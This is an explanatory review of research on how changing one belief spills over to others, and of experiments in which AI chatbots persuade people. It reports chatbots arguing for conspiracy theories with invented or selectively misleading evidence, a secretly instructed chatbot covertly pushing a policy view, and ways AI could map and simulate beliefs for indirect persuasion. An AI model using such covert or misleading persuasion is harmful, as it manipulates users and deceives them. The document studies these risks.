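Someone might see a 20% chance that emissions fall to near zero, and a 30% chance of warming above 1.5 degrees if they do and 80% if they don't. That person should then put the overall chance of such warming at 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 70%. Predictions calculated this way correlated with people's direct estimates at 0.65 to 0.86, depending on the event. Leaving out the conditional probabilities made the predictions much worse.

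This map covers one person's beliefs, and its arrows come from what that person thinks causes what, so it avoids many of the problems with survey correlations. The survey could still have created some of the coherence, because people answered the related questions in one sitting, as McGuire's students did.

The map can be used to predict how much a change in one belief should change others. If a lesson raised the person's 80% belief to 90%, their estimate of the chance of warming would rise from 70% to 78%. If they also put the chance of a dangerous rise in sea levels at 70% with warming and 20% without it, their overall estimate for that rise should go from 55% to 59%, half as much as their estimate for warming changed.

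Schotsch and Powell tried to produce a change like this with a three-minute video on how greenhouse gases trap heat. The 252 people who passed the checks in the second session had seen either the video or nothing. Those who saw the video scored 1.27 SD higher on a quiz about the mechanism, but it did not detectably change their estimates for warming or how strongly they thought emissions affect it. The experiment would probably have missed an effect below about 0.35 SD. Since the first belief didn't detectably change, the experiment couldn't test whether changing it would also change the beliefs further down the chain.

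The failure matters for any persuader who plans to start a chain of belief changes by teaching a fact, because people can learn the fact without revising the belief it supports. The video may have made attitudes to climate policy slightly more favourable, but apparently not by changing the beliefs on the map. *Using a mental model approach to undercut the effects of exposure* (Jamieson, Gibson and Jamieson, 2025) reports more success with background explanations about vaccines in two randomised trials. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *‘Mental Model’ Approach Shows Promise in Reducing Susceptibility to Misconceptions* says only that such explanations "may help undercut" misconceptions.

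### Predicting who will change

Dalege and van der Does used a network for a different prediction. Their 979 participants had all expressed at least slight doubt about the safety of genetically modified (GM) food or childhood vaccines. Each person rated 20 beliefs about one of these topics. Twelve were moral, such as whether GM food benefits children, and eight were about what others think, such as the share of doctors who consider GM food safe. In the second of three surveys, most participants read a message saying that scientific reports had found GM food or vaccines safe. Different versions of the message appealed to different values or groups. A control group read nothing.

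The researchers predicted that people whose beliefs conflict would change more. They measured the conflict, or dissonance, around belief i as

Hᵢ = Σ ωᵢⱼ × |bᵢ − bⱼ|,

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the person's positions on two beliefs, from −1 to 1, and ωᵢⱼ is the partial correlation between those beliefs in the whole group. Suppose someone puts the belief that doctors consider GM food safe at 0.8 and the belief that scientists do at −0.2. The link between these two beliefs was 0.30, so the pair contributes 0.30 × 1.0 = 0.30 to the person's dissonance.

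People with more dissonance did change more. Dissonance before the message correlated at 0.24 with how much a person's average attitude had changed by the end of that survey, and dissonance after the message correlated at 0.13 with the change over the next ten days or so. Dissonance before the message accounts for about 6% of the variation between people in the first change.

The study also compared the network with a simpler model in which every link was set to 1, which few other studies have done. In the simpler model, the correlation with change during the second survey fell from 0.22 to 0.16 for average attitudes and from 0.27 to 0.20 for individual beliefs. Over the following days, the network's advantage was only 0.02 for both. Knowing which beliefs go together therefore helped a little, even though the network's links had no causal direction.

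Indirect persuasion requires much more than predicting who will change. The formula gives the gap between a person's estimates of doctors' and scientists' confidence the same weight in both beliefs' scores, but the person could close that gap by raising the estimate for scientists or lowering the one for doctors. The scores also don't show whether a message about doctors would change the belief about scientists. The experiment did not test this by varying one belief at a time, and its messages had little effect overall.

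Even the average attitude did not always change in the intended direction. Among people who began with negative views of vaccines, those with more dissonance tended to become more negative after the message. That group had only 43 people, but the pattern was similar for GM food. Dalege warned in a Santa Fe Institute article that people with conflicting beliefs may resolve the conflict in a way the persuader didn't want.

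Careless answers could explain some of these results. Someone who answers carelessly would show high dissonance because their answers contradict each other, and large changes because they answer differently in the next survey. The network might improve the prediction because contradicting oneself on two questions whose answers usually agree is a good sign of carelessness. Constant carelessness wouldn't explain why dissonance fell by 0.31 SD during the second survey, but the questionnaire itself may have caused that fall, since dissonance fell about as much in the control group.

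### Scientific consensus as a gateway belief

That network's 20 nodes included people's beliefs about what scientists think. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed the gateway belief model in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. In this model, learning of the scientific consensus makes people more likely to think that climate change is real and human-caused, and to worry about it. These changes then increase their support for public action.

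In an experiment with 1,104 Americans, people estimated the share of climate scientists who agree that humans are changing the climate. Most then read one of several versions of a message about the consensus, and everyone gave a second estimate at the end. The messages raised estimates by 12.8 points compared with the control group. The researchers fitted a chain of regressions to the changes in people's answers, with each answer on a scale from 0 to 100:

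| Change of one point in | Goes with a change in | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | Belief that climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Perceived consensus | Belief that humans cause it | 0.15 |
| Perceived consensus | Worry, including the part through both beliefs | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | Support for action | 0.08 |
| Belief that humans cause it | Support for action | 0.08 |
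| Worry | Support for action | 0.19 |

Multiplying along the paths and adding them gives

0.12 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.19 = 0.04

points of support for each point of perceived consensus. A message that raises perceived consensus by 12.8 points should therefore raise support by about half a point out of 100.

The experiment did not randomly assign changes in perceived consensus, so the usual objection to mediation analysis applies to every link after the first. Average belief in climate change rose by 3.9 points during the survey and support rose by 1.7. The rise in perceived consensus accounts for only about 1.5 and 0.5 of those points, so something else evidently affected the answers too. Telling people that scientists agree on human-caused climate change also comes close to telling them the next belief in the chain.

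Van der Linden and colleagues analysed changes within the same people, so stable differences such as lifelong party loyalty can't easily explain the links in their model. Critics such as Dan Kahan argued that years of publicity about the consensus had hardly changed public opinion and that people interpret science to suit their political identity. The researchers replied that past campaigns had reached too few people and that Republicans in the experiment responded more than Democrats. Their reply is a good defence of the claim that messages change perceived consensus, but it doesn't show that perceived consensus changes anything else.

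*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measured the message's effect on each outcome directly, with 10,527 people recruited online. The last column of the table applies the 2015 regressions to the new effect on perceived consensus. It is a rough guide because it assumes that all the answers have similar spreads.

| Outcome | Effect of the message | Spillover ratio | Prediction from 2015 |
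|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 SD | | |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 SD | 0.13 to 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.07 SD |
| Worry | 0.05 SD (−0.01 to 0.10) | 0.11 | 0.05 SD |
| Support for public action | No direct effect found | | 0.02 SD |

The predictions for beliefs and worry are surprisingly close. Two meta-analyses of earlier experiments, cited by Većkalov and colleagues, found similar effects: 0.56 SD on perceived consensus and 0.09 to 0.12 SD on attitudes such as belief and worry. The size of the change in these attitudes is therefore fairly well established, though some of it may come directly from the message rather than through perceived consensus.

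The chain's prediction about support for action is harder to judge because the predicted effect is only 0.02 SD. The 27-country experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 0.07 SD if its three groups were equal in size. Confirming an effect of 0.02 SD would take about 40,000 people per group. The null result therefore doesn't refute the full chain, but it shows that telling people about the consensus is a poor way to win support for climate policy.

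Lowering perceived scientific consensus may also weaken belief in climate change. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes experiments in which sceptical articles or a conspiracy video lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. Dolan (2025), in *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, reports on a study in which misinformation lowered perceived consensus, which in turn tended to lower belief in human-caused climate change and support for action. A persuader could therefore cast doubt on scientists' agreement instead of disputing the physics. The evidence that change passes through perceived consensus has the same weakness here.

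### Are factual beliefs easier to steer than party politics?

Spillover was larger for factual topics, though not by as much as one might expect. The op-eds on transport and taxes had a spillover ratio close to zero, while perhaps an eighth to a fifth of the change in perceived consensus carried over to beliefs about climate change. This is close to the rough estimate of 0.2 for the effect of beliefs about rising inequality on judgments of fairness. In both cases the first belief gives people a reason to revise the second. The consensus message nearly states the belief it is meant to influence indirectly, so its ratio probably overstates what an unrelated argument about scientific agreement would achieve.

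Party loyalty doesn't seem to prevent the first step. The consensus message corrected misperceptions more among people on the right and those with little trust in climate scientists, perhaps because their estimates had further to rise. But politics can also make it look as if one factual belief has changed another. *Attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines may have “spilled over” to other, unrelated vaccines* compares American surveys from before and after the pandemic. Liberals' attitudes to flu, measles and other vaccines became more positive, and conservatives' became more negative. People's opinions of the COVID-19 vaccines may have changed their opinions of the older ones, or each side may have followed its leaders and news sources in revising its view of vaccines in general.

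Politics may also affect how much a change in one belief changes another. In Schotsch and Powell's study, over a quarter of Republicans thought that warming would do almost nothing to cause at least one of three harms: rising seas, worse storms, or droughts and fires. Suppose two people think that seas have a 20% chance of rising dangerously without warming, but one puts the chance at 28% with warming and the other at 84%. If an argument makes both of them 20 points more confident that warming will happen, the first person's estimate for dangerous sea-level rise should increase by 1.6 points and the second's by 12.8 points, eight times as much.

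## Experiments on persuasion by AI

Most experiments so far gave everyone the same short text or video, and several hardly changed the treated belief. A chatbot can answer objections and keep supplying evidence for as long as the conversation lasts. If that changes the treated belief more, the goal belief can also change more, even when the link between the two is weak.

### How AI compares with expert persuaders

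*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy proposal for the UK from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best of 1,154 online workers, selected through a four-round persuasion tournament, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Some later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

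| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points, or 0.43 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 30 points, which is plausible for such a scale. This is a large effect for one conversation, but on Mechanical Turk, Coppock and Green's op-eds moved opinions on the topics they covered about as far.

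The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers had to type, which may have made them less persuasive if they were used to talking to people face to face.

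In this experiment the AI asked for the donation directly, so the result doesn't show that changing an attitude changes behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. A persuader who wants people to act therefore can't assume that changing their opinions will make them do so.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectable. AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

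### Information matters more than personalisation

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

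Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

The restriction changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People also enjoyed the slower conversations less, but their ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly twice as much as their enjoyment ratings. This fits the explanation that information caused most of the persuasion.

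This makes spillover harder to study. An op-ed makes only a handful of points, so a reader can check whether any of them applies to a second topic. Among 37 claims, a few may well bear directly on the second belief, so a change in that belief might not be spillover.

Personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive in an earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. They trained others on conversations labelled with such information and with nine facts about each person, such as age and party, or used the information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no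 method added more than one point. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

That is discouraging for a persuader who hopes to use a map of each listener's beliefs, though the study didn't test such a map, since none of the personal information described how a person's beliefs influence each other. The models without personal information could also learn about people by talking to them, so the comparison measures only the benefit of having information in advance. Responding to someone during the conversation may help more. In the same study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, although they could also include more information.

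*When Information Affects Attitudes* is more encouraging for mapping, since arguments against the beliefs people called central changed their attitudes more. The two findings are compatible. The choice of which belief to argue about may matter a great deal, and a short explanation written beforehand may still add little because the AI can find the right belief by asking.

Training a model to persuade may matter more than either. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

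### Spread to conspiracy theories nobody discussed

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that a conversation with AI can change beliefs it didn't cover. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then spent about eight minutes discussing the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had instructed to argue against it. The others talked to the same model about firefighters, the medical system, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

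The argument reduced belief in the chosen theory by 16.8 points out of 100 compared with the control conversation in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points in the second. The first reduction hadn't shrunk two months later. It was much more durable than the effects in the policy experiments, perhaps because people don't hear a stream of new counterarguments about a past event.

Participants in the first experiment also rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in these theories, excluding the one discussed, fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 in the control group. The difference of 4.69 points is 28% of the effect on belief in the discussed theory. The ratio is lower in standard deviations (0.21 / 1.15 = 0.18) because all participants started out believing their chosen theory, so those starting ratings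 varied less and the same change in points counts as more standard deviations.

Average belief in the theories that people had believed beforehand fell by 9.39 points in the treatment group and 3.32 in the control group. The difference was 6.07 points at first and 5.34 points two months later. These are among the largest and most lasting effects on untreated beliefs in any of the experiments so far.

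The numbers above need some caution because they come from the original analysis. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal issued an expression of concern after the researchers found inconsistencies in their dataset. A news release by Phelan describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows that a coding error had added to the public data. The researchers' September 2026 correction, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has slightly smaller samples but gives the same reduction of about 20% in the chosen belief. Belief in unrelated theories still falls, though the spillover ratio may have changed somewhat.

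It is also doubtful that the fall in the first belief caused the fall in the others. Costello and colleagues told the AI to refute the theory at hand and to make people's beliefs less conspiratorial, and when they analysed the conversations, they found that the AI often encouraged critical thinking. The argument that thousands of people couldn't have kept a faked moon landing secret applies just as well to conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. A participant who accepts it can reject both theories without either rejection influencing the other.

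Participants may also have realised what the study was about, because they saw the same list of 15 conspiracy theories again after an AI had spent eight minutes arguing them out of one. The effect lasted two months, so it is less likely that they simply wanted to please the researchers, though some may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

Researchers could separate these routes by having the AI use only facts about the particular event, such as the temperature at which steel weakens, with one group, and only general reasoning about secrets and evidence with another. If both approaches reduced belief in the chosen theory equally but only the general reasoning affected other theories, there would be no useful link between the beliefs themselves.

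### From conspiracy theories to attitudes towards Jews

A conspiracy theory about a group of people is more obviously connected to another attitude. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued against the person's theory in the first condition and discussed working from home in the second. In the third, people read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counterarguments.

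The debunking conversation substantially reduced belief in the theories compared with the other conditions, and ADL describes the reduction as durable. It also improved opinions of Jews among people who began with an unfavourable view.

This looks more like useful spillover than the fall in belief in other conspiracy theories does. Someone who stops believing that Jews secretly control the media has lost a reason to dislike them. Rabb and colleagues note that the overlap between antisemitism and these theories suggests that prejudice may lead people to believe them. If influence ran only that way, refuting a theory would leave the prejudice unchanged, so the result suggests that believing the theories also increases prejudice.

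But refuting an accusation against Jews is partly an argument about Jews. The AI might explain how a false accusation led to persecution, which could create sympathy even in someone who kept believing the theory. The third condition helps address another explanation, that people simply respond to disapproval of their belief, but it doesn't separate the effect of losing the belief from the effect of everything else the AI told them. An additional group could talk to the AI about the history of Jewish communities without mentioning any conspiracy theory. If this group's attitudes toward Jews improved as much as those of people who heard the refutation, losing the conspiracy belief would explain little of the improvement.

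### When AI argues for a conspiracy theory

The same technique can make beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it. The AI was a version of GPT-4o in the first three of four studies. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

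| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard version, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence, and arguing for the truth gave it no detectable advantage on average. In exploratory analyses, belief in theories the AI hadn't discussed also rose after it argued for a theory and fell after it argued against one. So the spread in the 2024 study probably wasn't specific to debunking.

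It doesn't show how the change spread, because either kind of argument can generalise. For example, a person who comes to believe that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft has accepted that governments secretly harm the public, which is most of what many other conspiracy theories require.

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds. In about 15% of those conversations, the AI failed to make the case and often argued against the theory instead, which reduced belief by 14.4 points. If *x* is the average effect in the remaining conversations, then

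0.852*x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55, so *x* ≈ 7.8 points.

Accurate arguments for these mostly false theories were therefore still about two thirds as effective as unrestricted ones. The AI could select suggestive facts, leave out the context and let the listener draw the false conclusion.

Fact-checking each claim separately may not prevent harmful indirect persuasion. A persuader could make only true claims about the treated belief and count on the listener to draw a false conclusion about something else.

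A model can also refuse an instruction to persuade. The fourth study used four leading models with their ordinary safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted a theory as instructed, raising belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, lowering belief by 14 points.

This study also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they were to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of a theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the AI argued against it, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model that argued for it. Claude, Gemini and Grok nevertheless moved private belief by similar amounts in both directions.

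In a linear map, raising or lowering a belief by the same amount has equal and opposite effects on whatever it influences. The link between believing a theory and promoting it clearly doesn't work this way, perhaps because people worry about looking foolish. The gap in posting between the two kinds of conversation was just as large among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the AI's direction, so part of the effect on posting must have occurred without such a shift in belief.

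The conversations also raised people's trust in AI, which nobody had argued about. In the first study, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI argued for a theory and by 0.37 after it argued against one. People who already trusted AI more were also easier to persuade in either direction. A chatbot might therefore make someone easier to persuade later by first arguing for something they half believe. But the second finding comes from comparing different people, and Costello and colleagues didn't test whether raising a person's trust makes them easier to persuade.

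### Hidden persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation happened. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, however, the secretly instructed chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring up universal basic income (UBI). Its effect on attitudes to UBI was about a tenth as large as the effect of one open conversation (0.034 against 0.36 SD), and the interval around the 0.034 estimate runs from zero to 0.069.

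The chatbot's persuasion was covert but direct, because it argued about UBI itself. To persuade people indirectly, it might have argued that automation will destroy most office jobs, without mentioning UBI.

There were few openings to raise UBI, even though it touches on jobs, money and technology. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the secret condition had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered UBI, but it had come up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

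Rarity explains less of the weak result than one might think. Being in the secret condition raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points, so the average effect on those who heard it because of the experiment was about

0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 SD.

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Lack of exposure accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold difference, and something about the hidden arguments accounts for the remaining factor of five.

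One possible reason for the open conversation's larger effect is length. The sentences about UBI had a median total of 54 words in a hidden attempt and 212 in the open conversation. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends on the amount of information. The effect of the hidden arguments may also have faded, whereas the open conversation took place minutes before the final questions. Among people who had an opening for UBI in the last 24 hours, the hidden arguments had an effect of 0.10 SD, but these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Hearing more arguments didn't seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third, but didn't change their minds more.

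People in the secret condition were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 SD.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy isn't the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved a five-question index by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and undetectable after nine.

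One of the five questions provides an accidental test of indirect persuasion. The chatbot's instructions concerned mental health, but the survey also asked whether children under 16 should be banned from social media. Belief that heavy use harms young people's mental health fell by 0.18 SD. Support for the ban fell by 0.045 SD, with an interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.03. The spillover ratio would be about 0.25, similar to the ratios for climate beliefs and inequality, but the result is also compatible with no spillover. The test wasn't preregistered, and some of the conversations may have touched on bans directly.

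### Do laboratory effects overstate AI's influence?

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because researchers pay people to have conversations they would seldom have otherwise. They cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, noting that a 14-minute discussion is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey and that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness.

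There are good replies. The hidden instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers didn't train the model to persuade, which can make a model much more persuasive. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had used the chatbot for only four weeks. Even a small percentage of all chatbot conversations is also a very large number, and it may grow as people ask chatbots about more of their lives.

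Other features of the experiment, however, made persuasion easier. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, and most had no firm allegiance to either side on basic income. On abortion or immigration, chances to persuade people would be rarer and their opinions harder to change.

A persuader can also start the conversation. Campaigns already send people text messages, and an AI can keep talking with anyone who replies. Laboratory effects are a better guide to these conversations, at least for the people who stay to talk. The gain over existing methods may still be moderate. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

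The laboratory results are reasonable estimates of how far AI can move a treated belief during a willing conversation about it, but not of how far it would move a whole population. An indirect persuader might find willing conversations more easily. Someone who asks a chatbot about careers would expect a long answer to cover automation, but not basic income. However, only part of the change in the person's belief about automation would carry over to their belief about basic income. At a spillover ratio of 0.2, the chatbot would have to move the automation belief by about 0.34 SD to match the 0.07 SD that brief, direct mentions of basic income achieved. That is nearly as much as the open conversation moved its own topic.

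## How far AI could improve belief maps and indirect persuasion

The spillover ratio of 0.2 describes a few links that researchers happened to test. A persuader with a better map might find a belief with a stronger link to the goal. AI could help by mapping people's beliefs through conversation, simulating how they would respond to an argument, and learning from experiments on large numbers of users.

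### Maps drawn from conversation

Rating all 19,900 pairs among 200 beliefs would take one person about 44 hours, but a language model can supply rough estimates much faster. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma, 2025) found that GPT-4o can reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes, even on dissimilar topics. A persuader could use such a model to estimate every pair without a survey. The result would still be a map of static constraint, with the same ambiguities as a network estimated from survey answers.

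Models can also infer beliefs from what people have already written. Papakonstantinou, Zhiteneva and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Belief Inference*, trained a version of GPT-4o to rate people's positions on topics such as abortion from their posts in a Reddit debating forum. On a seven-point scale, its ratings came within one point of the agreed human rating 82% of the time, about as often as individual human raters' did. For writers absent from its training data, its ratings came that close 73% of the time.

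The researchers then calculated how the inferred beliefs correlated across 346 writers. These correlations agreed moderately with those from an American survey (r = 0.56). The writers averaged only nine posts each, so few had discussed any particular pair of topics. Long chatbot histories might fill such gaps, but they would mostly make the correlations more precise, not show which belief influences which.

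An AI interviewer can ask people directly how their beliefs influence one another. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) proposes that language models interview people, extract the causal claims in their answers, and combine them into a graph for each person on which researchers can simulate interventions. With the *Visual Network tool*, a model interviews someone about an issue and summarises their beliefs as short statements, and the person then draws links between beliefs that support or conflict with each other. In a study of meat-eating, both the beliefs and the links were satisfactorily reliable across two sessions. But people can consistently report a link between two beliefs even when neither influences the other, so reliability doesn't show that a message about one belief would change the other.

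*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether an interview helps predict how a person's views would change. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning (rules about what can be built where). During each interview, it built a causal network of the person's reasons and used it to choose follow-up questions. In a separate questionnaire, people reported their current views and how these would change in hypothetical situations, such as cameras whose footage was kept for only two days.

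Language models then read the interviews and predicted the answers. The best model inferred current beliefs correctly 78% of the time, while people who answered the same questions again two weeks later matched their own answers 85% of the time. For changes in belief, the best model came close enough to the person's answer 69% of the time, compared with 86% for people's own repeated answers. Giving the most common answer scored 58%, and several models hardly improved on that.

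Information about one topic was also of little use for another. The table shows how well GPT-4o predicted changes in belief.

| Information given to GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's background only | 39.8% |
| Someone else's interview on the same topic | 39.3% |
| The person's own interview on a different topic | 44.6% |
| The person's own interview on the same topic | 63.1% |

This is a problem for a persuader hoping to find unexpected routes between distant topics. Longer interviews tended to improve predictions of people's current beliefs, but predictions of change stayed within one percentage point of those from the shortest interviews. When the models predicted a change, they usually got its direction right, but they were much worse at predicting whether the person would change at all.

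Even perfect predictions in this test would not show whether indirect persuasion works, because the participants were predicting their own reactions to imagined policies and nobody tried to persuade them. Someone may sincerely say that better privacy rules would change their view of cameras, then find another reason to oppose the cameras once the rules exist.

### A simulated listener that seems human

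In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore and colleagues simulated people in persuasive conversations. Each simulated listener had a small Bayesian network linking one of 27 propositions, such as "Social media are making people stupid," to an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs. After each message, a language model split the text into arguments and identified which beliefs they addressed. The program then updated the network's probabilities, and a language model wrote the listener's reply.

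GPT-5.4 then rated how human the listeners seemed, from 0 to 100, based on 50 conversations of each kind and the beliefs reported after each message.

| Listener | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simulation with a Bayesian network | 81.3 |
| Real people | 80.0 |
| Ordinary language model | 64.7 |
| Language model with the network described in its prompt | 64.2 |

The difference between the network simulation and real people was not statistically significant. Describing the network to an ordinary model didn't help, so the improvement seems to have come from the explicit rule for updating beliefs, not from knowledge of the links.

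A high score doesn't show that the causal links are right. The judge assessed whether a listener's replies and changes of mind looked plausible, and a listener can change its mind at a plausible pace for the wrong reasons. One language model proposed the beliefs and the causal links between them, and another supplied the probabilities by estimating how a randomly selected American adult would answer, so the links didn't come from data on people.

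The updating rule also makes it hard to test the arrows. When a message supports belief B, the program raises the probability of every combination of answers in which B is true, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new probability of the proposition T is

P(T) = P(T | B) × new P(B) + P(T | not B) × (1 − new P(B)).

In an example from the paper, T has a probability of 66% if B is true and 34% if B is false. An argument that raises B from 50% to 70% therefore raises T from 50% to 56.4%, a spillover ratio of 0.32. Reversing the arrow between B and T would give the same result, because the calculation depends only on how often the two beliefs go together. The simulation thus assumes that static constraint produces dynamic constraint, and a persuader would need to test that assumption.

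In a more demanding test, 84 people talked with an AI about whether social media make people stupid, then reported their beliefs again, including the supporting ones. Moore and colleagues started each simulation from a real person's beliefs and compared the simulated final beliefs with those of other people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network simulation and 0.145 for both ordinary models. The researchers consider this a pilot result, and such a small difference gives little reason to trust one set of links over another.

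The network simulation did avoid one serious error. The researchers tested a deliberately poor persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false, and it moved ordinary simulated listeners more than GPT-5's arguments did. One simulated listener that started at 3% agreement with internet censorship was still at 3% after talking with GPT-5, but ended at 92% in a separate run with the repetitive persuader. Among six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked first or second with the ordinary simulated listeners but last with the network simulation. Using ordinary simulations to search for effective arguments could therefore produce arguments that work only on simulations.

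The same paper includes a calculation much like the search for the best belief to target in a vaccination campaign. It changes each belief in the network slightly, finds the one that moves the proposition most in the desired direction, and estimates how large a push that belief would need. In 13% of the cases tested, either no belief moved the proposition the right way or the required push exceeded a very high limit. The calculation takes much less effort than an experiment on people, but its results can be no more accurate than the probabilities the language model supplied.

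### Where simulated people go wrong

Other tests have compared simulations with particular people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. They then tested how well six language models could reproduce each person's answers.

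None of the models could reproduce people's initial views from their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. When the models started from their own guesses, their simulated final views were also wrong. When they started from people's real views, five of the six showed no systematic bias towards one side, but their average errors ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. Some of the models' accuracy may have come from staying near the starting view, since many people hadn't changed their minds.

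The simulated people changed their views more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts. The models also ranked the comments by how convincing each person would find them, and these rankings were almost unrelated to people's own. The ranking failure matters more to a persuader than the average error, because a persuader needs to know which argument will convince a particular listener.

The finding that models change simulated views too often seems to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, whose models too often predicted no change. The tasks were different, and the models' predictions may depend more on how the question is posed than on a consistent account of how people change. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used 12 models to repeat an established study of how beliefs change in social networks. The models failed to reproduce people's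 initial beliefs and conformed more to those around them than people do.

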